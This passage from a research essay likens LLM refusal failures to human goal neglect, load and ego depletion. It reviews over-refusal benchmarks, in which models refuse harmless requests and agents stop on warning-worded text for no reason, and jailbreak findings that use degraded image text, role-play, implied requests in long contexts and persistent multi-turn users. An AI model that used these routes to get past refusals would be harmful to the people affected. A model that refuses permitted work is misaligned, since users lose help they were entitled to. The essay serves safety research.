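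Repetition might also raise d_i, as it seems to have done for toxic text. Researchers should therefore first compare failure rates across copy counts without adjustment, which is valid because the copy counts are randomly assigned. If failure rates were similar across copy counts but β was positive in the full regression, that would suggest that a stronger habit and better recognition had cancelled out. Researchers could check this by adding the harmfulness direction to equalise d_i across questions.

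An easier version would run the same regression on an existing model with public pretraining data, using real harmful requests matched for topic and severity. But widely published information tends to be less dangerous than information that is hard to find, so developers may train models less strictly to withhold it. Frequent continuations would then seem to override refusals that were weak from the start.

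## Refusals of harmless requests

If practice makes refusal a habit, enough safety training should make the model refuse even when it should answer, much as newly learned shape names came to interfere with colour naming. A word such as "kill", which appears in many requests the model has learned to refuse, would then trigger a refusal whatever the rest of the request means, and more training would make this worse. The detector account explains refusals of harmless requests without habit, since a model that refuses anything slightly suspicious will also refuse some requests that are harmless.

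### Alarming words in harmless questions

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violence in video games, and historical events. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts, made by changing a few words in the harmless questions. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person.

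With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully answered none of the harmful ones. Mistral 7B fully or partly refused only 1.6% of the harmless questions but fully answered 64% of the harmful ones. Adding a safety system prompt raised its refusals of harmless questions to 18.8% and reduced its full answers to harmful ones to 3.5%.

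Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which models react to particular words and miss the meaning of the sentence. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training, but the training data is not public, so they could not check.

Some of Llama 2's answers look as if a habit of refusing interfered with them. When asked about killing time at an airport, it first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. It also fully refused 24 of 25 questions set in a safe context such as a video game, and often mentioned the game while refusing. The model had apparently recognized the harmless meaning and refused anyway, although a learned rule against discussing violence even in games would explain the second case equally well.

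### Varying the refusal sentence

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim tested which part of the training data causes over-refusal. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They varied the stock refusal sentence but kept the harmful requests and the explanations for refusing them essentially the same. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after fine-tuning. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests, and the other two sets contain harmful ones.

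| Response to harmful requests in training | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explanation only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Refusal sentence only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Explanation, then refusal sentence | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then explanation | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |

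Kim and Kim found that putting a refusal sentence before the explanation cut the share of XSTest questions answered from 71% to 39%, with little change on harmful requests. Answers with any disclaimer counted as refusals. Length does not explain the difference, because the model still answered 74% when they shortened each explanation to one sentence, about as long as the refusal sentence.

"Thank you for asking!" declines nothing, but it did almost as much damage as a refusal. Part of the problem therefore seems to be the fixed opening, which becomes a well-practised first response that cautious text then follows. This fits Cohen and colleagues' network, which learns most from consistent pairings. Varying the sentence helped in Llama, as expected, but made no difference on XSTest in Gemma-2-9B. In Mistral-7B, it also raised harmful answers on AdvBench from 1% to 10%.

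In a further experiment, the researchers trained five versions of each model, one for each of five chosen words. In each version's training data, the refusal sentence appeared only in responses to the roughly 51 harmful requests containing that version's word, and all other harmful requests got only an explanation. For each word, they then asked 50 new harmless questions containing it. The table gives the percentage that Llama answered, and its middle column averages the four versions trained on other words.

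| Word in the question | No refusal sentences | Sentence tied to another word | Sentence tied to this word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| drug | 80 | 83 | 70 |
| kill | 82 | 82.5 | 76 |
| money | 60 | 42 | 36 |
| steal | 64 | 65.5 | 52 |
| shoot | 88 | 88.5 | 72 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison because both involve training with some refusal sentences. They differ by 11 percentage points on average. This comparison matters for "money" because most of its drop occurred whichever word the refusal sentences were tied to. Each difference amounts to only three to eight questions, but across five words and four models, the version trained on a word always answered the fewest questions containing it, or tied for the fewest.

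This is good evidence that a refusal can attach to a surface cue. More practice also had the predicted effect. The Llama model trained on refusal sentences alone answered 48% of XSTest after 256 safety examples, 32% after 512, 24% after 1,024 and 16% after 2,048. It already refused nearly all harmful requests after 256 examples, so the extra practice mostly added mistaken refusals. The model trained on explanations alone stayed at about 70%.

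If the number of ordinary instructions stayed at 1,024, harmful requests also grew from a fifth of the training data to two thirds, which could have taught the model to expect requests to be harmful. That can't be the only cause in Llama, since the explanation-only model saw the same proportions. But in the other three models, explanation-only training also led to somewhat more over-refusal as the safety data grew.

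A model can refuse harmless requests without being trained to refuse. Kim and Kim gave base models no further training and put three examples of responses to harmful requests in the prompt. Llama answered 81% of XSTest when the examples contained only explanations and 52% when they also contained refusal sentences. Three examples are too few to build a habit by repetition, so the model was either copying their form or drawing on refusals it had seen in pretraining.

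### Safety and over-refusal across models

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measured over-refusal on a larger scale. A language model rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and three other models voted on which were safe. The resulting set has 80,000 requests, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between how often they refused harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order on both.

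Some developers reduced over-refusal by making models more permissive in general. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on the hard harmless requests fell from 57.4% to 12.7% over three releases, but the last release refused only 62% of harmful requests. Instructing the model in a system prompt to be helpful and safe raised its refusal rate by about 35 percentage points on harmful requests and about 55 on harmless ones.

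*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports results for six commercial models on several of these tests, run in August 2026. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless requests, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
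| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish these models, but they still refuse harmless requests on the newer tests. Models that refuse more harmless requests on OR-Bench still tend to refuse more harmful ones on HarmBench, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Opus 5's figures exclude requests that a separate classifier blocked, which made up about half of all its refusals in Jordan's screening. Including them raises its refusal rates to 23.6% on OR-Bench and 94.3% on HarmBench, and lowers the correlation to 0.89. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only six models.

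Training can weaken the coupling. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 15 base models on 200 harmful requests and 1,800 ordinary ones. When the training refusals began with a reflection on the request, written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B answered 96% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 64% after training on plain refusals. It answered at most 1% of the harmful requests either way. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt did not close the gap between Kim and Kim's models, so the benefit seems to depend on what the model was trained to write.

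Alarming wording can also affect newer models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) worded the same legal restriction on a document either as a warning or as plain facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped in all seven tasks when it read the warning and in none when it read the facts, although it should have stopped in both cases. GPT-5.4 stopped 95% of the time with the warning and 48% with the facts. The pattern did not hold consistently in a second set of tasks.

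### A reversed habit or a low threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for over-refusal. It treats refusing a harmful request as a hit, answering one as a miss, and refusing a harmless request as a false alarm. Suppose that each request gives the model some impression of harm, and that the model refuses when this impression exceeds a threshold. If the impressions from harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, then

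d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The first measure, d′, is the distance between the two curves, or how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, c, gives the position of the threshold, and a lower value means more refusals of both kinds.

Based on Jordan's figures for HarmBench and the hard OR-Bench requests, Haiku 4.5 has a d′ of 2.6 and a threshold of −0.85, while Gemini 3 Flash has a d′ of 2.4 and a threshold of 0.28. The two models are about equally good at telling the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and Haiku refuses more of the harmless ones mainly because its threshold is lower.

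System prompts also mostly affect the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with system prompts that differed in priorities and level of detail. The average threshold (c) fell from 0.51 with the vaguest prompts to 0.36 with the most specific, while discriminability (d′) barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. At those averages, refusals would rise from about 75% to 80% of harmful requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% of harmless ones. The models differed widely in d′, but the three leading commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their estimates are rough.

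Training on stock refusal sentences made Llama worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. d′ measures this ability, and it would not have changed if training had only lowered the threshold for refusing. On AdvBench and XSTest, d′ is about 2.6 after training on explanations alone and 1.8 when a refusal sentence comes before the explanation. With refusal sentences alone, it falls from 1.8 to 1.3 as the number of safety examples increases from 256 to 2,048.

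That could come from a habit triggered by certain words or from a detector that has learned to treat those words as evidence of harm. Researchers can't tell the two apart from hits and false alarms, because either would make the model refuse the same questions. They need to measure the model's impression of harm separately from its refusal.

They may be able to do this with the model's activations, since the directions for harm and refusal largely differ. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the harm direction in the open-weight model GPT-OSS separates matched harmful and harmless requests with a d′ of 5.01. At that separation, a threshold midway between the two distributions would misclassify about 0.6% of requests, though XSTest questions could be harder to separate than these pairs.

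Existing evidence suggests that over-refusals come from several learned cues rather than a single low threshold. Xue and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests had activations closer to those of refusal triggers than accepted requests did. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that one direction captures refusals of harmful requests across tasks, while over-refusals vary with the task and span more dimensions. If over-refusals came from a weaker version of the same harm signal crossing a low threshold, they should have shared that direction.

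A more decisive test would measure the harm direction in models like Kim and Kim's, where the refusal sentence is tied to one word. If refusal is a habit, the models should refuse more harmless questions containing "shoot" after this training, even when the questions' harm scores have not risen, and removing the harm direction should leave many of those refusals in place. If a detector is responsible, training should raise these questions' harm scores, the models should refuse questions with equal scores equally often whether or not they contain the word, and removing the harm direction should eliminate most of the mistaken refusals.

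## Mental load and refusals during demanding tasks

In goal neglect, people understand and remember a rule but fail to act on it. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues' network is worse at naming colours when the task units that support colour naming are weak. If refusals need the same kind of support, a language model might refuse a harmful request made on its own but answer it during a demanding task.

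### Losing the goal when conflict is rare

In 2003, Michael Kane and Randall Engle studied how Stroop performance depends on working-memory capacity, the ability to keep information in mind despite distractions. They varied how often the word matched its ink color. When most words matched, people with low capacity made more errors than others on the few that did not. Reading the word usually gave the right answer, so nothing corrected people who had stopped following the instruction to name the ink color. When most words did not match, the frequent conflict reminded people of the instruction, and capacity mattered less.

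Kane and Engle distinguish keeping the goal active from resolving the conflict. In the Stroop task, people who lose the goal make errors by reading the word instead of naming its color. Difficulty resolving the conflict slows correct answers even when people keep the goal active. In *Goal neglect links Stroop interference with working memory capacity* (2012), working memory capacity correlated with interference only in a printed version of the task with mostly congruent trials, which also suggests that the difficulty is keeping the goal active.

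Hood, Charbonneau and Hutchison found in *Once Established, Goal Reminders Provide Long-Lasting and Cumulative Benefits* (2022) that reminders can make up for low capacity. They measured students' capacity by having them memorise letters while checking arithmetic. The students then did 384 Stroop trials, three quarters of them congruent, and stopped every 24 trials to say a sentence aloud. One group of 99 repeated the goal, which was to name the colour and not the word, while another 100 said that the task was part of their psychology class.

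Among students who said the irrelevant sentence, those with lower capacity showed more interference in their errors (a correlation of −0.40). Among those who repeated the goal, the correlation was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The benefit appeared after the second reminder and lasted for all 24 trials until the next one.

In a separate experiment, 104 students said both sentences at different times, in random order. The goal reminder had no reliable benefit: the correlation was −0.30 after it and −0.42 after the irrelevant sentence. Hood and colleagues suggest that mixing the two sentences led students to disregard both. This is plausible, but they proposed it only after seeing the result.

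### Two kinds of load

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on limited processing or memory, and its effect depends on what it occupies. Lavie, Hirst and colleagues (2004), in *Load Theory of Selective Attention and Cognitive Control*, found that distractors interfered less when a display was demanding to perceive, and more when people had to fill their working memory or coordinate two tasks. According to their theory, perception always runs at full capacity, so an easy display leaves capacity that goes to the distractor, whereas working memory keeps track of what is relevant, so occupying it makes distractors harder to ignore.

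In *Working memory load and distraction* (Konstantinou, Beal and colleagues, 2014), people identified a target letter while ignoring another letter nearby. When they were also remembering one coloured square, they responded 134 milliseconds slower if the nearby letter conflicted with the target than if it matched. Remembering four squares reduced this difference to 104 milliseconds, but silently rehearsing a set of random letters increased it.

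Later experiments have cast doubt on both halves of the theory. In *Reduction in Distraction Due to Perceptual Load*, Snowden and Gray (2025) looked for the perceptual effect in six experiments and did not find it. In the first experiment, a conflicting letter worsened people's scores on a combined measure of speed and accuracy by 197 milliseconds with an easy display and 202 with a hard one.

Hood and colleagues describe similarly mixed results for memory load in the Stroop task. Eyal Kalanthroff and colleagues found more interference under a heavier load in 2015, but Moss and colleagues found little or no effect in four experiments in 2020. Hood and colleagues point out that the later study never included a long run of congruent trials, during which people could forget the goal. Memory load may matter mainly when the task also gives people a chance to forget the goal.

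### What load could mean in a language model

If these results apply to refusals, refusals should weaken when a harmful request arrives in the middle of demanding work. They should weaken more when nearly all the other requests are harmless, and recover when someone restates the rule.

However, a language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, so it has no general reserve of effort for a second task to use up. Divided attention, distance within the context, or difficulty interpreting a request could still cause similar failures.

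Attention can be divided because each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it reads. Suppose one relevant token has a score of s and n other tokens have a score of 0. The relevant token's weight is then

weight = exp(s) / [exp(s) + n].

With s = 8, the weight is 0.75 among 1,000 other tokens but only 0.04 among 64,000. If training raises s to 12, the weight among 64,000 is 0.72. Long texts can therefore dilute attention, but a model can learn to compensate, so this is not the kind of fixed limit that load theory assumes in people.

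Distance could have a separate effect if models have had little practice using information from far back in a text. A safety rule in the system prompt can be tens of thousands of tokens away from the answer. A rule learned in safety fine-tuning is in the model's weights, which are equally available at every token, so only the harmful request can be far away.

The remaining possibility is that the model has trouble decoding the request. It has to work out what the user is asking for before it can judge whether the request is harmful, so it may detect the harm late or not at all. This is a form of the detector account, and unlike the other two possibilities, it predicts failures even in short prompts.

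### Extra tasks and scrambled text

In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) kept each problem the same but made its presentation harder. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematical word problems, chains of statements and analogies. Each prompt contained several problems, and the model had to answer one of them. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points.

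| Change to the prompt | Mathematics | Chains of statements | Analogies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Also remember three words | +0.2 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| Also count keywords | −6.1 | −2.4 | −4.2 |
| Also do arithmetic | −3.2 | −2.9 | −6.4 |
| Shuffle the steps within each problem | −13.2 | −2.5 | −20.7 |
| Shuffle the steps of all the problems together | −34.4 | −14.2 | −31.2 |
| Leave part of the problem to be inferred | −7.9 | −36.9 | −11.3 |

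These models had much more trouble piecing a problem together than doing two tasks at once. Adding a second task, the standard way to load a person's memory, lowered their scores by at most 6.5 points, while scrambling the text or leaving something implicit lowered them by up to 37.

Gupta and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise load from a model's activations. For second tasks and scrambled text, it almost always scored the harder version of a prompt above the easier one. For problems with an implicit part, it ranked a random harder prompt above a random easier one only 70.5% of the time, although these problems caused the largest single drop in accuracy. If load were one quantity inside the model, the scores should have tracked the drops in accuracy more closely. But the two versions of these problems are also harder to tell apart, because leaving one detail implicit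 changes the prompt less than adding a task does.

The benchmark measures accuracy, and a model could get more problems wrong under load without refusing less often. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model refused 21.54% of harmful requests in simple prompts and 4.04% in longer, denser ones. The model therefore answered most of the harmful requests even without the load.

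### Long texts and implied harm

Adding irrelevant text affects refusals differently across models, which suggests that length alone does not weaken them. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of text to harmful tasks given to agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. With random text after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the abstract but to about half its original level according to the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high.

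Some of these changes probably have little to do with safety. Over the same range, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals. A model that can no longer follow a task may decline it or produce nonsense, and neither response is strong evidence of whether it would refuse a harmful request that it understood.

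Moving the added text helps separate the effect of distance from that of dilution, because attention is spread over the same number of tokens either way. In both models that Hadeliya and colleagues compared, performance on harmful tasks fell faster when the text came between the task and the answer than when it came before the task. Distance therefore seems to affect how well a model carries out a task, although this comparison did not measure refusals.

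In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) separated context length from the difficulty of recognising harm. They gave 15 models 100 harmful requests, which the text either stated outright or only implied. The table shows the average percentage of safe responses, with the implied requests grouped by how much reasoning was needed to infer them.

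| Harmful request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stated outright | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Implied, least reasoning | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| Implied, most reasoning | 52 | 40 | 40 |

When the request was explicit, adding 64,000 tokens of text lowered the average rate of safe responses by only 5 points. Making the request implicit lowered it by 40 points or more with no added text, so neither distance nor diluted attention can explain most of the failures. Added text made implicit requests somewhat harder to refuse, and it affected a few models even when the request was explicit. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of safe responses, for example, fell from 100% to 55%.

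The models had generally inferred what the text implied. They were accurate when they had to combine harmless information in the same way, and the position of the information in the text made little difference. Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful purpose, so a model that missed the implication would have scored as safe. The failures therefore came after the model had inferred the request, when it had to identify its own conclusion as something to refuse.

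This looks more like a gap in safety training than goal neglect. Most refusal examples start with an openly harmful request, so a model trained on them gets little practice at judging a purpose it has inferred. The leading models also differed widely. With 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 75–82% of the implied requests, and Gemini 3 Flash to 2–14%.

### Text that is hard to read

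Many models accept images as well as text, and some systems convert long documents into images to save tokens. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, showed such models 770 harmful requests as images of varying quality. The models gave harmful answers most often when the text was degraded but they could still transcribe most of it. They usually gave few when the text was sharp, and almost none when it was illegible, because they could not tell what the request was.

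Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of harmful answers peaked at 42.9%, up from zero when it received the same requests as ordinary text. The rate for the largest Qwen3-VL model tested peaked at 67.4%, up from 31.4%. These requests used a role-play framing that itself weakens refusals. Without the framing, Qwen3-VL gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the degraded images, 3.1% of the sharp ones and none of the plain-text requests. Poor legibility therefore weakened refusals even without role-play, but most of the peak rate depended on combining the two.

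Song and colleagues call this "cognitive overload" and propose that deciphering the text takes resources away from judging whether it is safe. One simple version of this idea is that the model gives more harmful answers because a degraded image produces fewer tokens than a sharp one, so the model does less computation on it overall. This version failed their test. When they added blank space to the degraded images until they produced as many tokens as the sharp ones, Qwen3-VL's rate of harmful answers stayed about the same, at 69.4%.

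The number of layers may be a more relevant limit than the number of tokens. Each token passes through a fixed series of layers. Probes detected harm in early layers when the image was sharp, but only in deeper ones when it was degraded. If the model uses its early layers to work out the letters, fewer remain to turn recognized harm into a refusal. Blank space would not help, because it adds tokens but no layers. Writing out the text should help, because the transcribed words then go through every layer again as ordinary text.

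Song and colleagues tested a remedy of this kind by telling the models to transcribe the image, assess whether the text was harmful, and only then respond. Qwen3-VL's rate of harmful answers fell from 67.4% to 4%. The models refused none of 300 harmless questions about documents and answered them better, although their outputs became about twice as long.

The size of the improvement does not show that overload was the cause, because the same instruction also told the model to check for harm and to refuse if it found any. That reminder alone might have produced much of the improvement. To find out, researchers would need to test the transcription and the safety check separately.

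The result does not necessarily contradict load theory, in which a demanding display reduces interference from distractors. People in those experiments were supposed to ignore the distractor, whereas the blurred text contains the information that should make the model refuse. It is more like a faint stop signal in a human experiment, as are harmful requests in rare languages.

### Restating the rule

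In 2023, Yueqi Xie and colleagues proposed the self-reminder, a close equivalent of a goal reminder. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) describes it as instructions, placed before and after the user's request, to act responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content. The method requires no training and puts the rule right before the answer.

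In later tests by Weng and colleagues, models given reminders of this kind refused most of a set of harmless requests. With the self-reminder, they refused 83.6% of the harmless requests, and 41.0% of jailbreak attempts still succeeded. With a different safety reminder, they refused 85.2% of the harmless requests, and 30.5% of the jailbreaks succeeded. With either one, the models refused harmless requests more often than jailbreaks. The requests came from tests designed to provoke each kind of error, so the error rates in ordinary use would be much lower. Even so, the reminders evidently did not help the models tell the two groups apart.

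Hood and colleagues' experiment did not show this drawback, as students made almost no errors on congruent trials with or without reminders. Following the instruction "Name the colour, not the word" gives the right response on every Stroop trial. A safety rule, however, requires refusal only for some requests, and a reminder of the rule does not help the model identify them. The reminder may mostly lower the model's threshold for refusing, as more specific system prompts did.

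A reminder should work better if the model gets it only when it is likely to help. Weng and colleagues built a system that reads the model's activations on a request and chooses how to intervene before the answer begins. It let through slightly more jailbreaks (35.2%) than the stronger of the two fixed reminders, but refused fewer of the harmless requests (55.7%). This is a better balance, though the rate of mistaken refusals is still high. The system also depends on the activations containing the right information, so it cannot help much when the model has failed to decode the request.

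### Reasoning before the answer

Written reasoning could strengthen refusals by giving a model more steps in which to detect harm that it would otherwise miss. It could also weaken them, because it puts more text between the request and the answer, and much of that text may be about how to do the task.

In Fu and colleagues' tests, models refused more of the implied requests when they used more reasoning effort, particularly in longer texts and when the implication was harder to find. Judging by their reasoning, the models seemed to be recognising the harmful purpose more often. If extra text were the main problem, longer reasoning should have made refusals rarer. Some unsafe answers remained even at high effort.

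The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter as well as its length. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) sorted the steps of models' reasoning into types and found that steps in which a model questioned the request, which it calls "cognitive brakes", were common before safe answers and almost absent before unsafe ones. The correlation could also arise because a model that has already recognised harm is more likely both to question the request and to refuse it. A better test is to insert a question into reasoning that lacks one, as the paper's proposed defence does.

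*Self-Guard* (2026) tries to prompt the same kind of reflection by putting safety reminders around the request, so that the model considers possible harm as it reasons. Developers can also train models to reflect this way. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a model trained to recover when its reasoning becomes unsafe. In one example, the reasoning starts to go wrong but the model still refuses, and in another it considers the ethics of the request from the start. Such reflection did not increase over-refusal in the models that Si and colleagues trained.

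Reasoning can help with two of the possible causes of failure. It helps with decoding by making an implied purpose explicit, and with distance by restating the rule close to the answer. To tell which matters more, researchers could have a model write only a neutral summary of what the user wants before it answers, and compare this with having it write only a restatement of the rule. If decoding is the main difficulty, the summary should restore more refusals than the restatement.

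### Testing whether rare conflict matters

The prediction with the best support in people is the least tested in language models. Fu and colleagues varied the amount of text around a harmful request, and Gupta and colleagues varied the number of problems in a prompt, but neither varied how often the model met something it should refuse.

Researchers could give a model queues of 100 short customer messages to answer, of which it should refuse 1, 10 or 50. Every queue would end with the same harmful request, and because the queues are equally long, any decline over many turns would affect them all equally. If the model is prone to goal neglect, it should answer the last request most often when none of the earlier messages are harmful.

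A model might also refuse more after many earlier refusals simply because it copies its own recent answers. Deleting those answers from the context but keeping the customers' messages would leave it nothing to copy, without changing how often harmful requests appear. If the difference in refusals disappeared, imitation would be the better explanation. If it remained, restating the rule every 24 messages should reduce it, as it did for the students in Hood and colleagues' study.

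## Fatigue and refusals in long conversations

If refusing takes effort, a model that has turned down many requests should be more likely to give in to the next one. Goal neglect implies the opposite, because frequent refusals would keep the rule active. Ego depletion, the idea from psychology that self-control runs down with use, is supported by only weak evidence in people.

### Ego depletion in people

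Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion" in 1998, proposing that every act of self-control draws on the same limited supply, much as different movements can tire the same muscle. In the usual experiment, one group starts with a task that demands self-control and the other with an easier version. Both groups then do a different task, and depletion shows up as a worse score in the first group. A common starting task is to cross out every letter "e" in a text for several minutes, then switch to a rule that exempts some of the e's.

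Researchers usually report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) write in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that their earlier analysis of published experiments gave a d of 0.62. With a d of 0.62, a random person from the rested group would outscore a random person from the depleted group 67% of the time. But small studies are more likely to be published when chance has made their effects large. They add that when Carter and colleagues corrected for this in 2015, the estimate fell close to zero.

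Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. All but one laboratory had predicted a substantial effect. The combined effect size was d = 0.04. Only three laboratories found an effect that differed reliably from zero, and one of those effects was in the opposite direction.

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that participants had never practised crossing out every "e", so the harder rule gave them no habit to override. Hagger and Chatzisarantis replied that time pressure creates an urge to respond to any "e", and that earlier experiments had also left out the practice stage.

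Dang (2016) offered another defence in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, which reanalysed data from 2,058 of the participants. The harder task had left people barely more tired than the easy one. Among people given the harder task, those who found it effortful did worse on the next task, but effort made no such difference in the easy group. This is suggestive, but Dang examined four ratings and found the pattern in only one. People who struggle with a hard letter task may also struggle with the next task for reasons unrelated to depletion.

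Vohs and colleagues ran a larger test in 2021, with over 3,500 people at 36 sites. Twenty sites used the letter task with its practice stage, and at the other 16, people wrote without using certain letters. The combined effect size was d = 0.06, and the data neither clearly supported depletion nor ruled it out.

Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, criticise both versions. Crossing out letters for up to 15 minutes is boring, and coping with boredom may take self-control, so the comparison group may have been depleted too. After the writing task, people had to guess things like the number of seeds in a watermelon, which doesn't require overriding a habit.

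Vadillo, Gold and Osman (2018), in *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, avoided the dispute over letter tasks by using the Stroop task to deplete people. They reanalysed data from 2,062 people who also worked on anagrams, some of them unsolvable. Those who had already done the Stroop task gave up on the anagrams no sooner than those who had not. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of d = 0.18 about 98% of the time, but the Stroop task was short, at 63 test trials.

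Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023) report in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* that one multi-laboratory test did find a reliable effect, with a d of 0.10. At that size, a rested person would outperform a depleted one 53% of the time. Their own experiment with 187 people found no effect on Stroop performance, but it could reliably detect only a d of about 0.4 or more. If short acts of self-control do deplete people, the effect is too small to be a useful guide to anything else, including refusals in long conversations.

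These experiments lasted minutes, so they are weak evidence about people who work on one task for hours. Such people may get sleepy, bored or less motivated, whether or not self-control draws on a limited supply. Vadillo and colleagues found that persistence hardly fell over a 30-minute session (a correlation of −0.05), but half an hour is too short to settle the question. A proper test would measure people's self-control in the same way before and after several hours of work, and compare them with people who spent the time on something undemanding.

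### What a model carries from one message to the next

Applied to language models, the fatigue account predicts that earlier refusals make later ones less likely, whatever else the conversation contains. But a model has no obvious resource that refusing could deplete, because its weights don't change during the conversation and it carries only the text in its context from one message to the next.

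If a researcher pasted fifty refusals by another model into a conversation, the model reading them would respond exactly as if it had written them. Reading about someone else's self-restraint, by contrast, does not use up a person's own. So if refusals weaken over a conversation, the cause must be how the model responds to the accumulated text.

A fresh context should therefore restore refusals fully, unless the product copies notes from one chat into the next. But this restoration would not be evidence of fatigue, because every explanation based on the text of the conversation predicts it.

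There are at least three such explanations. A persistent user may eventually find wording that works, or may add details that make the request seem more reasonable. Long stretches of harmless work may lead to goal neglect. The model may also stay consistent with its earlier replies, just as an answer that starts to comply tends to continue complying. Consistency could therefore make later refusals more or less likely, depending on whether the model refused or complied earlier.

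*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) uses the term "reasoning fatigue" for a model's tendency to waver or give in after a user has disputed its factual answer for several rounds. The term describes when the failure happens, and any of the three explanations could account for it.

### Fifty replies to a persistent user

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models in conversations much longer than those in most safety tests. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal, involving either medical advice that should come from a professional or weapons. A separate classifier judged whether each reply was safe.

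Salmani and Lewis count messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. Up to depth 11, each side wrote two versions of every message, and the researchers scored all the resulting branches. For the longer test, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and goal. The table shows the percentage of safe replies.

| Model and goal | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
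|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

In one Llama run charted reply by reply, the rate fell to roughly 45% by depth 11. Each figure covers replies at a single depth, so the decline cannot come from longer conversations having more chances to fail.

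That problem affects some other studies. In *SAGE*, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) reported that, with older models, harm rose steadily as conversations lengthened, up to seven turns. Their main measure counts a conversation as harmful if any turn is harmful, so a model with a constant 5% risk per turn would score 23% after five turns and 30% after seven.

Two details of Salmani and Lewis's results fit fatigue poorly, though the results resemble it at first. Averaged over the six rows, the rate of safe replies fell by 47 points over the first five replies after the opening one, and by only 19 over the next 45. And if refusing drains a limited supply of effort, that supply should have had a chance to recover once the model started to comply. Safe replies became rarer instead, which better fits consistency with earlier concessions.

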